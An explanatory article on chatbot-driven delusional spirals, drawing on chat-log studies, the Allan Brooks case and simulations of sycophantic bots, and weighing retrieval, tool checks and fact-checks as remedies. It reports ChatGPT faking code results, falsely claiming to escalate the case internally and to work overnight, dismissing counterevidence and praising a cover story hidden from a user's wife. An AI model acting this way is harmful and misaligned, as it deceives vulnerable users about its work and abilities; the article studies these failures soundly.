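# Injecting retrieved evidence and fact-checks into escalating AI conversations

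## What it means to bring outside evidence into a drifting conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use chatbots for company, advice and work, and some conversations last thousands of messages. In 2025, newspapers began to report on users who came away from such conversations convinced of plainly false things, such as that the chatbot had become conscious or that they had overturned physics. Researchers call a long conversation a delusional spiral when the user's confidence in a false belief rises because the chatbot keeps confirming it.

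A grounding intervention is any step that brings in outside information to correct a conversation's course, such as a web search, a calculation or a note from a fact-checker. It is not obvious that this works. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points to clinical work in which contradicting a delusion often achieved nothing. But people in a spiral need not have delusions in the clinical sense, and the users studied in these papers came without official diagnoses, so it is unclear how many of them evidence could have persuaded.

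### How a spiral forms

A model produces each reply from its context, which is all the text it is given, including the earlier conversation and the user's new message. Suppose a user named Marta writes that she has found a pattern in the bonus ball of the national lottery, and the chatbot replies that she has noticed something most people miss. Both messages are now part of the context. When Marta returns with a refinement, the model is continuing a text in which the pattern is already accepted, and a doubtful reply would be inconsistent with everything before it.

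The chatbot's first reply shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user more than the evidence warrants. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a university news article on the chat-log research, attributes this tendency to training that rewards pleasing the user. It also notes that such conversations lack the pushback a friend or therapist would give.

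Mehta and colleagues tried to measure how much users and chatbots each contribute to delusional conversations. They used a language model to label 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people as endorsing a delusion or not. They then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsing message raises the odds that later messages will also endorse a delusion, with an effect that fades every turn. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot (a coefficient of 5.68, against 1.25 for the chatbot's effect on the user), but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve. Because delusional messages often followed one another closely, these slower-fading effects accumulated, and the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09 on the log-odds scale. That roughly triples the odds that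 the next chatbot message endorses a delusion.

This evidence shows only what precedes and predicts what. An unmeasured third factor could drive both sides, and Mehta and colleagues consider the experiment that would settle the matter unethical. If their account of the loop is right, a correction that reaches only the user leaves the most persistent part of the loop in place, because the chatbot's earlier messages are still in the context.

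### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues used nearly the same material, 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some of these users had already appeared in the press, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new mathematics, helped find participants. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour and had a language model apply them. The model's judgements matched the researchers' own in 77.9% of a sample of 560. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the paper's introduction gives more than 80%), and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

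One code, which marks messages in which the chatbot explains away counterevidence, bears directly on grounding interventions. In the codebook's example, a user's method for factoring numbers had just failed to produce a factor, and the chatbot replied that the idea was not wrong and that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification." In another log, the user carried out a grounding intervention by hand, bringing in articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed the material and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

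Moore and colleagues count 6,145 messages in which the chatbot dismissed counterevidence, an average of 2.7% of chatbot messages per user, with at least five in 16 of the 19 logs. The figure is weak because the human majority confirmed no cases in the 20 messages that the team used to validate this code. The percentage is also a share of all chatbot messages, most of which had no counterevidence to dismiss. The study does not report how often the chatbot explained evidence away when there was some. It also missed much of the evidence that software might have supplied, since the researchers removed messages hidden from the user, which typically include the output of search and other tools.

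Most of the logs come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models might behave better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, taken from 18 of the users, to newer models. At each user message, the model received the real transcript up to that point and wrote its own reply, which a second model judged for 16 behaviours. On the excerpts chosen for delusional endorsement, the original chatbots had endorsed a delusion in 85.4% of replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. The rate of explaining away counterevidence was 22.4% for the original chatbots, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 13.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

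Newer models do better, but some of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They picked excerpts that already contained the behaviour, and when they ran GPT-4o itself again on the same excerpts, it endorsed a delusion in only 36.7% of replies. They also didn't feed the replies back into the conversation, so the test measures single steps and can't show how a spiral builds. The length of the conversation matters too. When the researchers added 350 more of the earlier messages before the excerpt, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest models in the test.

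Such tests also differ from ordinary use because researchers usually reach a model through its API, the interface meant for programmers, whereas users talk to it in an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o in the chat window, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The percentages in *DelusionEval* also come from API tests, so they don't directly show what a user would see.

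A false story can also change how a model responds to information it would otherwise handle correctly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs conversations in which a user grows distressed, one with a delusional framing and one without. In the paper's opening example, the model recognises the risk and steps in when there is no delusional framing, but treats the self-harm as meaningful when there is. The users are simulated, although their personas derive from 40 real case reports. Still, a model that can misread such a serious signal inside a story may well misread a fact-check there too.

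### Three ways of bringing evidence in

Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or database and placing them in the model's context before it answers. When Marta asks whether anyone has studied her pattern, the chatbot runs a web search, which adds to its context three articles on how lotteries test their machines.

In tool-based verification, a program tests a particular claim. For example, Marta's rule might predict whether the next bonus ball will be odd or even, and she might believe it is right nine times in ten. The chatbot writes a few lines of code to test the rule on the last 200 draws and finds 103 correct predictions, about as many as random guessing would produce.

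Nobody in the conversation has to ask for an automatically inserted fact-check. For example, software monitoring a chat about a lottery picks out the sentence "the bonus ball follows a pattern", checks it, and adds a note that each draw is independent of earlier draws.

| | Retrieval | Tool-based verification | Inserted fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user asks, or the model decides to search | The user or the model | The monitoring software |
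| Who chooses the source | The search engine ranks documents; the model picks among them | Whoever selects the tool and the data | Whoever built or configured the checker |
| Who words the query | Usually the model, drawing on the conversation | The user or the model, in turning the claim into a test | The checker, from the sentence it picked out |
| Whom the evidence reaches | The model directly; the user through the reply and any links | The model directly; the user if the app displays the result | The user, the model or both, depending on the design |

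The row on wording matters because the phrasing of a search affects which pages it returns. A model that has spent 300 messages on Marta's pattern may search for "hidden patterns in lottery bonus balls", while someone new to the conversation would search for "are lottery draws random", and the two searches will probably return different pages. An inserted fact-check only partly avoids this problem, because its software also has to choose which sentence to test and how much of the surrounding conversation to read. The last row matters because the user and the model may not see the same evidence. A note that appears on Marta's screen but never enters the context has no effect on the model. If the note enters only the context, she learns of it only through the chatbot's paraphrase.

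### Four things that can happen to the evidence

If the result of the test of 200 draws reaches both Marta and the model, it may correct the belief. In that case, the chatbot replies that the rule does no better than chance, and Marta gives up the belief or at least becomes much less sure. They may also ignore the result, so that it stays in the context but the next message is about which tickets to buy.

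Absorption is harder to recognise. It means accepting contrary evidence as real but reinterpreting it so that the false belief survives. For example, the chatbot grants that the rule predicted only 103 draws correctly, then suggests that the operator must have changed the machines to hide the pattern. Marta keeps her false belief and now also believes in a conspiracy. An observer who checked only whether the chatbot had mentioned the evidence would count this as a success, and would also pass the chatbot's "Phase 1" reply in the real logs.

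Finally, the chatbot may select only the evidence that supports the user's belief. It truthfully reports that the rule once predicted six draws in a row but leaves out the rule's overall record. A run of six heads appears in about four out of five sets of 200 coin tosses, so the streak is very weak evidence for the rule, but Marta has no reason to know that. A chatbot that always behaved like this would be a factual sycophant, which says only true things but chooses the ones that confirm what the user believes.

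Outside evidence may affect the user and the model differently. The chatbot might accept the count and withdraw its support for Marta's belief, and Marta might then conclude that the company has silenced it. The model's replies would look corrected in a transcript, but Marta would still hold her belief, having fitted the chatbot's reversal into it.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probability theory has an exact rule for revising a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so someone 80% sure of a claim gives it odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The rule is:

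posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the weight of the evidence, is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged.

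Marta is 80% sure that her rule is right nine times in ten. We assume that otherwise it is no better than a coin flip. The next prediction fails. A miss has probability 0.1 if she is right and 0.5 if she is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Her odds fall from 4 to 0.8, a probability of about 44%. If the draws are independent, a second miss lowers the odds to 0.16, or about 14%. For 103 hits in 200 draws, the likelihood ratio is smaller than one in 10^40, which is enough to overturn any reasonable prior belief in the rule.

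Absorption avoids this by changing the likelihoods. If the operator sabotages the draws, misses are expected even when the rule is sound, and once Marta judges a miss equally probable whether or not the rule works, the ratio is 1 and the miss is no evidence against the rule. But how far sabotage can excuse a miss depends on how probable she thought it was beforehand. Suppose she would have given sabotage a 5% chance, assuming the rule works, and that a saboteur would make it fail every time. The probability of a miss if she is right is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, which raises the ratio only from 0.2 to 0.29, so the miss counts slightly less against the rule. To discount it entirely, she must treat sabotage as far more probable than she had any reason to before the miss.

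If a sycophantic chatbot would praise the rule whether or not it worked, its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave Marta's odds unchanged. If she instead doubles her odds after each compliment, ten compliments multiply them by 1,024 and raise her belief from 1% to about 91%. Even if the first compliment carried some information, she would be wrong to keep doubling the odds, because the later ones come from a context that already contains the first.

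## Allan Brooks: reality checks inside and outside the conversation

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, went through one of the best-documented delusional spirals. In May 2025 he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe that they had invented a form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The main account is an August 2025 New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who obtained the full transcript. DT Next carries a syndicated version, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a feature in the magazine Toronto Life, adds dates and several episodes that the newspaper did not report.

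Brooks kept trying to check the story as it grew, so his case shows what effect several kinds of evidence had in one real spiral.

### Asking ChatGPT itself

The conversation began on May 6 with a question about the number pi. Within hours ChatGPT was telling Brooks that his vague ideas about numbers that change over time were revolutionary. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it said Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

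Brooks came close to the right explanation on May 13, when, according to Milton, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and whether the discovery existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT answered that it wasn't role-playing and that he wasn't hallucinating. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the newspaper, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to whatever scene is under way.

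Like the chatbot's praise for Marta's lottery rule, the reassurances were almost worthless as evidence. Suppose ChatGPT would reassure Brooks every time if the theory worked and 99 times in 100 if it was nonsense. Each reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and 50 independent ones would multiply the odds that the theory worked by only about 1.65. But Brooks had no way to see this. He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice on whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, and he told the reporters that it had always seemed right.

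### Tests that ChatGPT designed and reported

Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT first suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem, a puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. It showed him how to run Python programs, and his laptop spent hours running code he couldn't read. ChatGPT then claimed that it had run a simulated attack on an industry-standard encryption method and that the attack had worked.

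The investigation in DT Next found that ChatGPT started by writing real programs but faked success when they made little headway. At one point it claimed that it could keep working while Brooks slept, which it couldn't do. The reporters showed the formulas and programs to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who found no merit in them. Tao said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat."

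A program's output can correct a false story because it doesn't depend on what the people in the conversation believe. Brooks's tests lacked that independence because ChatGPT chose the test, wrote the code and told him what the result meant. An error or invention at any of these steps could pass for a discovery. A better test of the encryption claim would have needed no expertise from him. Someone else could have encrypted a message with a secret key and asked him to send back the original text.

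Brooks came close to getting such a test. One of the security experts and officials he contacted answered. Milton describes this person as a cryptography expert who sent Brooks puzzles to crack with the theory and then stopped replying. The newspaper describes the same person as a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof.

### Friends, experts and a brother

Early on, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who could have raised the doubts that ChatGPT didn't. They responded with enthusiasm instead. "You might be onto something!" wrote Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who came to share the delusion. The friends had taken no part in the conversation, and their approval looked to Brooks like independent confirmation. It carried very little independent information, though, because they were reading ChatGPT's own presentation of the theory and couldn't judge the mathematics.

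On May 15 Brooks began sending messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts across North America. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious, and on May 17 it wrote that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable." Brooks started looking for agents when he took his son to school. This was absorption, because ChatGPT had made the silence part of the story. (The section on corrections shows numerically why silence can be explained away.) Silence from busy strangers is weak evidence anyway, since officials may well ignore an unsolicited claim from an amateur even if it is true.

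Brooks got a much clearer warning when his older brother visited and told him to snap out of it. The brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which replied with a long message that included a section on why he was not experiencing delusions of grandeur. It also offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. By then Brooks was playing the matter down in front of his brother, which gave his brother less to object to. The brother was right, but Brooks trusted ChatGPT more and let it interpret the warning.

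The lack of replies eventually made Brooks doubt the theory. In the third week, ChatGPT claimed to have used it to decode a signal from deep space, and Brooks wrote to the astronomer Jill Tarter and to dozens of junior researchers. Again nobody answered. He could understand why a famous scientist would ignore him, but it troubled him that all the junior researchers did too. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) also attributes his first doubts to the lack of replies. This silence plausibly affected him more than the earlier silence because secrecy can explain why a spy agency doesn't write back, but it is a poor explanation for dozens of junior researchers ignoring a report of a decoded signal from space.

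### Two questions to Gemini

The newspaper describes how Google's Gemini, a chatbot Brooks used at work, helped him break free. Milton reports that he had consulted it once before, with the opposite result. After the warning about surveillance, he presented his theory to Gemini, which replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be operating on a level "almost unprecedented in human history." Taken literally, the reply describes only how impressive the theory would be if it worked. Brooks shared the reply with ChatGPT, which agreed wholeheartedly, and he felt better for a while.

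By May 24 Brooks had realised that his earlier prompts were leading. He opened a new chat with Gemini, described a hypothetical person who had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency, and asked how likely it was to be incorrect. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and suggested that ChatGPT had probably failed to understand the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement. When Brooks asked about the successful benchmark tests, Gemini replied that ChatGPT had not solved anything and was producing text that sounded correct.

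One answer from Gemini was not enough to change Brooks's mind. He took Gemini's objections to ChatGPT, which defended the theory, then took that defence back to Gemini, which rejected it. After about 30 minutes of this, he no longer believed the story. ChatGPT also stopped defending the theory, apologised and wrote that the conversation had become a feedback loop.

ChatGPT's confession gives little reason to think that it had become more truthful, because a chatbot that agrees with its user will also agree when the user stops believing. Experiments covered in a later section show how readily models change their answers when users challenge them. ChatGPT's next messages give little reason to think so either. When Brooks said that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now," and some hours later it claimed that the case was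 awaiting human review. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) established that none of this was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission, and OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was telling the truth, it said yes. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left OpenAI, where he had worked for four years. He settled the question by asking the company.

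### Other models inside the same conversation

A test by the newspaper's reporters suggests that Gemini was not simply a better model than ChatGPT. They gave excerpts from the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, and had each model write the next reply. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation the excerpt came from. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, that he was obsessed and that he hadn't eaten that day. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

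The reporters concluded that Gemini recognised the delusion because it saw the story fresh, with the whole fantastic scenario in the first message. A fresh-context check applies the same idea by putting a claim to a model or person who has not seen the conversation that produced it. The test also suggests that a model doesn't need weeks of conversation to go along with a false story, since fewer than 20 messages were enough.

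But Brooks's first visit to Gemini shows that a separate conversation is not sufficient. The wording of the question seems to matter as well:

| | The message takes the theory for granted | The message asks whether the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the conversation with ChatGPT** | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 confirm the breakthroughs in the newspaper's test | ChatGPT reassures Brooks more than 50 times |
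| **In a separate conversation** | Gemini compares Brooks to a rare genius | Gemini puts the chance of a real discovery near zero |

Only an open question in a separate conversation produced a correction. However, the table should not be treated as an experiment. The upper right cell contains only ChatGPT because the newspaper does not report asking Gemini or Claude partway through the transcript whether the theory was true. It also does not say how many excerpts it tried or how often it repeated them, and it relied on the reporters' judgement of which replies were similar.

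The reporters also reached Gemini 2.5 Flash through the API, while Brooks used the chatbot, and the version he used is unreported. Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o that the same model can behave quite differently in the two settings. Brooks's open question may also have invited a sceptical answer, because he asked for the odds that the discovery was *incorrect*. Gemini had no proof to inspect, so it based its verdict on how improbable such a discovery was. That was a good reason for doubt here, but a checker that reasons this way would also reject the rare amateur who was right.

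Gemini's reply might have achieved nothing if it had come two weeks earlier. By May 24, Brooks had watched dozens of researchers ignore him, and he had enough doubt to see that his first prompts were leading. Clinicians disagree about his mental state. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist Brooks began seeing in July thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. If the therapist is right, Brooks's recovery is weak evidence about people whose delusions are fixed in the clinical sense.

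ChatGPT's memory also makes the check harder to repeat. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier chats, and OpenAI turns this feature on by default. "Because when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh," Toner told the reporters. Unless Brooks had first switched memory off, a new ChatGPT chat might have drawn on his earlier ones. Gemini had no access to his ChatGPT history, so it could respond only to what he chose to describe.

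### How other spirals ended

The newspaper's article also became an intervention. Gold's CNN report, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, describes a technology worker in upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James. He spent nine weeks convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had to free it. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement and told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT praised this cover story because "it buys us time."

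Then he read the article about Brooks. About halfway through he began to recognise himself, and by the end he had decided he needed professional help. NPR gives the same account and adds that he texted the article to friends, who sent their sympathy. They had known about his project but not how deeply he believed in it.

The article probably worked on James because it offered another explanation for what he had experienced, even though it contained no argument about his own chatbot. He had taken ChatGPT's intimacy and its talk of a shared mission as signs of a mind. Learning that a stranger had met with similar praise and urgency while working on worthless mathematics made those signs much more likely even without a mind. This lowered their likelihood ratio, so they became weaker evidence of one. He also read the article outside the chat, before ChatGPT could interpret it for him.

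Much the same happened to Chad Nicholls of Ohio, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. For six months he worked on a therapy chatbot based on what ChatGPT had told him was a new method of training AI. His tests kept failing, but each time he asked whether the work was real, ChatGPT replied, "Oh yeah, absolutely." He realized what was going on when he saw a television segment about Brooks.

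ChatGPT promised Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that her soulmate would meet her at a beach. Nobody came, but her spiral continued, as Brooks's did after his letters went unanswered. It ended about a month later, when she went to a bookshop to meet the same person and again nobody came.

The case of Joe Alary, which Milton recounts, comes closest to a fresh-context check by people. Alary believed he was building a caring operating system and nearing a grand theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward did not change his mind. He eventually hired programmers to build an interface and sent them his work, and they found meaningless blocks of code, each saved over the last. The programmers could inspect Alary's code directly, whereas Gemini had only Brooks's description of his own work.

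These people all came out of their spirals and were willing to talk to journalists, most of them through a support group Brooks helped found. People who read the same article and dismissed it are missing, so we can't tell from these stories how often any of these checks works. Two of the recoveries also depended on publicity about Brooks, so they aren't independent of his case.

### What Adler recommends

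Adler first advises AI companies to give chatbots a current list of their features and to test regularly whether they describe their abilities honestly. In Brooks's case, these measures would have addressed the chatbot's false claims that it had sent reports to OpenAI and its promise to work overnight, but not the mathematics.

His second proposal is to monitor the chatbot's behaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers, programs that label messages for signs such as excessive validation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Adler applied some of them to a sample of 200 messages from the transcript. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety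 loop." It is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

A classifier of this kind doesn't need to assess whether the mathematics is right, so a company could run it on conversations about any subject. For the same reason, it can't show that a claim is false. A real discovery might also attract constant agreement, so it makes sense to use the classifier to flag conversations that need a proper check.

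Adler also suggests nudging users to start new chats more often. OpenAI says it does this, and acknowledges that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Given Toner's point about memory, the nudge is likely to help only if the new chat doesn't carry over the old story. Adler also proposes conceptual search, which finds conversations by meaning instead of keywords and could locate other users in similar trouble. Finally, he wants better-staffed support teams. When Brooks reported serious psychological harm, OpenAI's support team first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler cites no trial showing that any of these proposals shortens a spiral.

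### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025, as part of a group of similar suits. He alleges that they rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, and that this harmed his finances, reputation and emotional health. Besides damages, he wants warnings about psychological dependency, regular audits by an independent monitor, and automatic reports to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs.

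Such a report would reach people from whom the user might otherwise hide what was happening, as Brooks did with his brother and James with his wife. Its value would depend on who received it. Brooks's best friend, for example, found the story as exciting as Brooks did.

OpenAI told Milton that the case was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. The company had not filed a defence by March 2026, and NPR's report, updated in August 2026, mentions no ruling. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, which covers another suit over the same model. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Brooks, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

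## A chatbot that tells only the truth and still misleads

Much of what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks was false. One remedy would be to restrict chatbots to true statements, for instance by having them retrieve and cite documents. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in a mathematical model, simulating conversations between a flattering chatbot and a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Some of these simulated users became almost certain of a falsehood even when the chatbot never said anything untrue.

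The simulations involve no real people or chatbot, but every quantity in them is explicit, so researchers can calculate how strong a grounding intervention would have to be to stop a spiral.

### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a claim. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The truth in the simulations is always H = 1, but neither the user nor the bot knows this. Each round has four steps:

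1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so and a 30% chance of saying they are safe.
2. The bot privately collects k facts that bear on the claim.
3. The bot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user revises her belief with the odds rule from the first section, and the next round begins.

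The facts resemble daily headlines. One might be that a study found, or didn't find, a link between vaccines and autism. Another might be that a child had a sore arm, or a severe allergic reaction, after a flu shot.

An impartial bot picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whichever report most increases the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated. In each round, the bot behaves sycophantically with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and impartially otherwise.

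Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. The day's headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a vaccine. A factual sycophant truthfully reports the allergic reaction. A hallucinating sycophant can do the same, or it can falsely claim that the study found a link. Each bot responds only to the user's latest message, so neither has a plan to convince her of anything in particular.

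Selective reporting of this kind also occurs outside the model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy in language models, meaning that they leave out relevant concerns because raising them would be uncomfortable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses "factual sycophancy" differently, for cases where a language model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false. The factual sycophant in this section does nearly the opposite, since it says only true things.

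Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence and gave the bot k = 2 facts per round. Each fact had a 3/5 chance of favouring H = 1 if H = 1 was true, and a 2/5 chance if H = 1 was false. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reached 99%. This threshold represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

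### Four pairings of bot and user

The researchers paired each type of bot with two types of user. A naive user assumes the bot is impartial. An informed user knows it may be sycophantic and knows exactly how a sycophantic bot would choose its reports. She doesn't know π, so she begins by treating every value as equally likely, then estimates π from the bot's replies while also learning about vaccines.

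| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinating bot** | The rate of catastrophic spirals rises with π, is significantly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.1, and reaches 50% at π = 1 | The rate is far lower; it is significantly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines |
| **Factual bot** | The rate is lower than with the hallucinating bot, but still rises with π and is significantly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.1 | The rate rises with π, is significantly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.2, and is higher than with the hallucinating bot |

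The upper left cell is 50% because at π = 1 the hallucinating bot confirms whatever the user says, so she receives no information about vaccines. Her early statements are as likely to be false as true, and the bot amplifies them.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some naive users too, but at every π above zero it caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the sycophantic bot, because a random invention is as likely to undo the effect of the last one as to add to it.

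Knowing about sycophancy helps users a great deal in this model. The paper's text gives no exact rates for informed users, but the marketing news site PPC Land notes that the vertical axis on the charts for these users stops at 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users, so their rates are about 1.5% at most.

Probability theory explains why these rates are so low. Suppose a user starts at even odds and interprets the bot correctly. When H = 1 is true, her odds on the falsehood average exactly 1 across all the conversations she might have. They can't reach 99 in more than one conversation in 99, because the average would then exceed 1. For an informed user, this limit applies to the average over all values of π, so the rate at a particular π can be somewhat higher. The large effects in the paper therefore depend on the naive user's mistaken belief that the bot is impartial, even though her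 arithmetic is correct.

Chandra and colleagues stress that the informed user is not entirely safe. They compare her to the judge in an economic model of persuasion, where a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. They also point out that a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

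A warning would probably protect real people less than it protects the model's informed user, who knows the chatbot's strategy more precisely than any real person does. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy and kept spiralling anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe.

An informed user is misled more often by the bot that never lies than by the one that hallucinates (lower right cell of the table). Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones. A fully sycophantic hallucinating bot agrees with the user every time, so she soon recognizes the sycophancy. A factual one has to contradict her whenever both of its facts go against her, which happens in 36% of the rounds in which she voices the falsehood. These contradictions make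 it look more impartial than it is.

A calculation from the paper's settings suggests a further reason. If the user knows that a hallucinating bot always flatters, its agreement is equally likely whether she is right or wrong, so she ignores it and stays near 50%. But she should not ignore a factual bot that always flatters. When she voices the false claim, the bot would find a confirming fact with probability 0.84 if the claim were true, compared with 0.64 given that it is false. Its agreement is therefore about 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true, and its disagreement is 2.25 times as likely if the claim is false. Listening to this bot brings her closer to the truth on average, but it also exposes her to unlucky runs of misleading facts.

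### Where the tipping point lies

Chandra and colleagues report how often users spiralled but give no formula for when a belief starts to reinforce itself. The calculations from here on derive one from their settings for the naive user and are not results from the paper.

Each confirming report multiplies the naive user's odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each contrary report divides them by 1.5. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a belief of 99% to odds of 99. Eleven more confirming than contrary reports would raise her odds from 1 to about 86, and twelve more would raise them to about 130, so she needs a surplus of twelve to reach 99%.

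An impartial bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic factual bot needs only one of its two facts to support the falsehood when the user voices it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she voices the truth, it reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. If p is her belief in the falsehood, she voices it with probability p, and the share of reports that favour it is:

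0.4(1 − π) + π[0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)]

At p = 0.5 this comes to 0.4 whatever the value of π. An undecided user gets misleading facts no more often from a sycophant than from an impartial bot, and on average she moves towards the truth. Flattery becomes dangerous after a few unlucky rounds have made her lean the wrong way. Her belief drifts towards the falsehood on average once more than half of the reports favour it, which happens when:

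p > 0.5 + 0.208/π

This tipping point is a belief of 71% at π = 1 and 92% at π = 0.5. For π below about 0.42 there is no tipping point, because p would have to exceed 100%. Spirals can still happen below that rate, and Chandra and colleagues found them at π = 0.1, but they need an unlucky run of facts the whole way. The sycophancy merely makes such a run more likely to continue.

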